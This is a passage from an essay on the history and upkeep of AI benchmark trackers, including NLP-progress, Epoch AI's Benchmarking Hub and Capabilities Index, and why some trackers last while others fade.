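Sebastian Ruder, who started NLP-progress, knew EFF's work. In his launch post, *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, he wrote that EFF and the AI Index "only cover a few language tasks", and he credited EFF for the cover image. He did not mention using its scores. Epoch's link to EFF is even weaker. In *Acknowledgements*, Owen and Rahman list the collections where Epoch's staff found entries for their database of AI models, including Papers with Code but not EFF. A paper could have passed from EFF to Papers with Code and from there to Epoch, but there is no documented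 example.

### NLP-progress: one field and plain tables

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of AI that deals with human language. Ruder created the NLP-progress repository on 22 June 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nlp-progress*. He wanted newcomers to be able to look up the usual datasets and the best results for a task. He also hoped to make it harder for researchers to present a new system favorably by comparing it with a weak one. As an example, he cited ten papers submitted to a 2018 machine-learning conference that all tested language models on the same dataset but gave very different figures for the "best" earlier score.

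Readers of Ruder's NLP-progress mostly needed to know which model was currently best, while EFF's readers needed to see the trend. The standard NLP-progress table has columns for the model, score, paper and code, with the best result on top. It has no column for the date, which EFF recorded for every score.

To add a result to NLP-progress, a contributor clicks an edit button, types a new row and submits a pull request. Under the rules in *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, contributors should prefer results from published papers, and a dataset qualifies only if at least one published paper has used it besides the one that introduced it. Where somebody already maintains a good leaderboard, as with SQuAD, NLP-progress links to it, whereas EFF copied such results into its own file and then had to keep the copies current.

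This design attracted many contributors. Ecosyste.ms lists 307 people who made commits, although a few appear twice under different email addresses. Ruder made the most, with 42. NLP-progress was busy for about three and a half years and then slowed sharply. By 30 March 2025 it had merged 482 pull requests and had 805 commits, according to RepositoryStats' *sebastianruder / NLP-progress*, but only 34 of those commits dated from 2022 or later.

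The last recorded update is from 28 July 2024. An automated check in August 2025 found no commits in the previous 90 days, although the site was still online in 2026. In the latest year that Ecosyste.ms covers, four people still submitted five pull requests, but nobody merged them.

Ruder gave no reason for the slowdown in these records. Papers with Code had imported the tables and made editing easier, so contributors may have gone there. General-purpose language models may also have reduced interest in separate tables for tasks such as dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words).

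### Epoch AI: running the tests

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and later became a non-profit with paid staff. It launched the Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024 with two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and MATH Level 5, the hardest questions from a set of high-school competition problems (Epoch AI, 2024). Epoch's own staff tested the models, instead of copying scores from papers as EFF had.

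Epoch AI tests language models with Inspect, the UK government's open-source software for such tests. Epoch uses consistent settings across models, and it runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average with a margin of error. Epoch's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes an overhaul that added a record of the prompt, answer and score for each question, and let staff add many results on the day of a model's release.

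Epoch AI links each result to its separate database of models, which gives each model's release date, developer and sometimes an estimate of the computing power used to train it. That database had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week, and its staff add others by hand.

The Hub also includes results from elsewhere. Its newest published size is for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on the Hub and covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sorts the 59 by source:

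| Source of the scores | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Epoch's own tests | 13 |
| outside leaderboards | 32 |
| developers' reports | 14 |

The 13 include four versions of FrontierMath, Epoch's own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. For most of its benchmarks, Epoch still collects other people's results.

### What testing gains, and what it costs

The main benefit of a tracker running its own tests is that the scores are comparable. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Its staff think the difference comes from the test settings, but they can't determine the exact cause because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and other details. A tracker that copied the 65% would have placed it beside rival scores obtained in other ways, and a ten-point difference is easily enough to change a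 ranking.

Copying has also become less informative since 2017. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer. If someone had kept up EFF's notebook from these announcements alone, most of the new tables would each have contained only one company's models.

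But a consistent test can still be a bad test. Epoch's GPQA test gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and one model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so its score is a poor measure of how much science it knew. The first version of FrontierMath turned out to have an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. The Switchboard transcripts behind the AI Index's speech chart had similar faults, and a tracker does not remove such faults by running the test itself.

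Testing is also expensive. Epoch relies on outside results for some benchmarks because running them would cost too much, and it can't test models that developers keep private. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for computing alone, three times EFF's entire grant for its work on AI progress. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the organisation had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million in 2025, although benchmarks were only part of its work.

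Some of Epoch's funding comes from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI commissioned the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations of their models' mathematical abilities. Epoch discloses these arrangements and publishes many of its test logs, but for FrontierMath it shows only the answers to a few public questions, since publishing the rest would spoil the test. Readers therefore have to take more on trust with FrontierMath than with EFF's scores, which anyone could check by opening the paper.

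### How saturation ages a tracker

A tracker can go out of date even if somebody adds new results every day. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its data shows how this happens on three mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong high-school students.

| Model | Released | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath (tiers 1–3) |
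|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | not listed | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | August 2025 | not listed | 87% | 25% |

In 2023, GSM8K was already too easy to separate the best models, and Mock AIME was still too hard. The Mock AIME score rose from 7% to 87% in less than 14 months, by which point that test was also becoming too easy.

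The obvious remedy is to keep adding harder benchmarks, as Epoch does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), for example, announced the July 2026 launch of EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model can learn from experience. But scores on old and new benchmarks can't be plotted as a single trend. A score of 25% on FrontierMath is a much greater achievement than 92% on GSM8K, but how much greater can't be calculated from the two scores.

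### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It uses the model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the ability of AI model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If the slope is steep, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of ability, so the benchmark will saturate quickly.

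Suppose there are three AI models and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of Easy is set at 0.

| AI model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

B took both tests, so its scores connect them. Its 95% on Easy implies an ability of about 3. Its 50% on Hard means its ability equals Hard's difficulty, so Hard's difficulty is also about 3. C's 73% on Hard puts its ability 1 unit above that, at about 4, and A's 73% on Easy puts A's ability at about 1. Although A and C had no test in common and got the same percentage, C's ability is about three units higher.

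With real data, the slopes are unknown too, and the scores don't fit perfectly. Epoch's researchers and their co-authors at Google DeepMind found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to 1,324 real ones. These came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and covered only about a fifth of the possible pairs. The units are arbitrary, and for the public index Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

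This makes it possible to measure progress across several generations of benchmarks. The paper estimates that the rate of improvement at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024. This estimate is not very firm, because the detection method also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

The biggest limitation of Epoch's index is that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved interpreting images. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also unreliable, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. And because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, a model's index, unlike a score in EFF's notebook, can change when new results for other models arrive.

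Like the benchmarks it is built from, the index is also an imperfect guide to how well models do ordinary work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

Epoch could not simply add EFF's old results to this scale, because the method needs systems with scores on both old and new tests, like B in the example. A program that learned to play Atari games in 2016 has no score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch leaves out all models from before 2023 because it has too little data on them.

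### Five trackers compared

| Tracker | Data entry | Funding | Scope | Licence | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | staff, scrapers, pull requests | one $199,000 grant | all of AI | CC BY-SA 4.0 | 2017, apart from a stray later result |
| NLP-progress | pull requests | none on record | language tasks | MIT | July 2024 |
| Papers with Code (original) | importers, readers, partly automatic extraction | Facebook, later Meta, from late 2019 | all of machine learning | CC BY-SA 4.0 | closed July 2025 |
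| AI Index | staff and outside data providers | Stanford and sponsors | AI research, industry and society | CC BY-ND 4.0 for recent reports | yearly, at least to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | own tests, leaderboards, developers' reports | grants, donations and commissions | mainly recent language models | CC BY; outside data keeps its own licence | active in November 2026 |

Paid upkeep is the most obvious explanation for why some trackers survive, but it doesn't guarantee survival. Epoch AI and the AI Index have paid staff, and NLP-progress faded without them, but the EFF project and Papers with Code had paid staff too and still ended. How long the funding lasts may matter more, because a tracker needs new work every month and a single grant can't pay for that indefinitely. EFF had one grant. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made nine grants to Epoch AI, worth about $47.8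 million in total, for benchmarks and much other work.

Narrow scope probably helped NLP-progress, which stayed active for years longer than EFF's notebook with no known budget. A researcher who knows one field can judge a pull request quickly, and links to other leaderboards save work. But the AI Index has the broadest scope of the five trackers, and it outlasted NLP-progress. Ruder also mentioned an older wiki page of NLP results that nobody was maintaining by 2018, even though it had a narrow scope and was run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society.

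Automation reduces the work of adding each new result, and Epoch could hardly keep up without it. But somebody still has to fix the software when it breaks and check its output, and Papers with Code closed even though it was automated. The revived Papers with Code relies more heavily on AI agents, but it is too new to show whether it will last.

Papers with Code is also the clearest evidence that a large institution's backing doesn't keep a tracker safe. Meta owned the site and could easily have afforded to maintain it, but chose to stop.

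Replacing old benchmarks does more to keep a tracker useful than to keep it alive. EFF stopped updating its tracker when 68 of the 129 metrics were still unsolved, so it had not run out of things to track. Papers with Code let readers add new benchmarks whenever they liked, but it still didn't survive. Epoch and the AI Index do add new benchmarks, but this may be a result of their survival rather than a cause, since a tracker with steady funding can afford to look for them.

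A sixth explanation fits the five cases better than any of these: when time or money is short, people drop side projects first. Publishing data about AI is the main job of Epoch and the AI Index. It was a side project for EFF, a civil-liberties group, and a small part of Meta's work, while Ruder had a research career to pursue. But it is easy to find an explanation that fits five cases after seeing how they turned out. The two survivors also share paid staff, institutional backing and new benchmarks, so nobody can tell from these cases which matters most.

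### When the data outlives the site

A tracker's data can survive after people stop maintaining the tracker, as EFF's scores did, if others can download and republish it. NLP-progress is also well protected against loss. Its data can be exported to a structured file, its licence is permissive, and other GitHub users have made more than 3,600 copies of the repository.

Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) also offers its scores for download, although anyone republishing the results from outside sources has to check their separate licences. Continuing the series would be harder, because Epoch's successors would need the private questions, the same test settings and the money to run the model to add a comparable FrontierMath score. EFF's successors could copy a new Atari score from the next paper.
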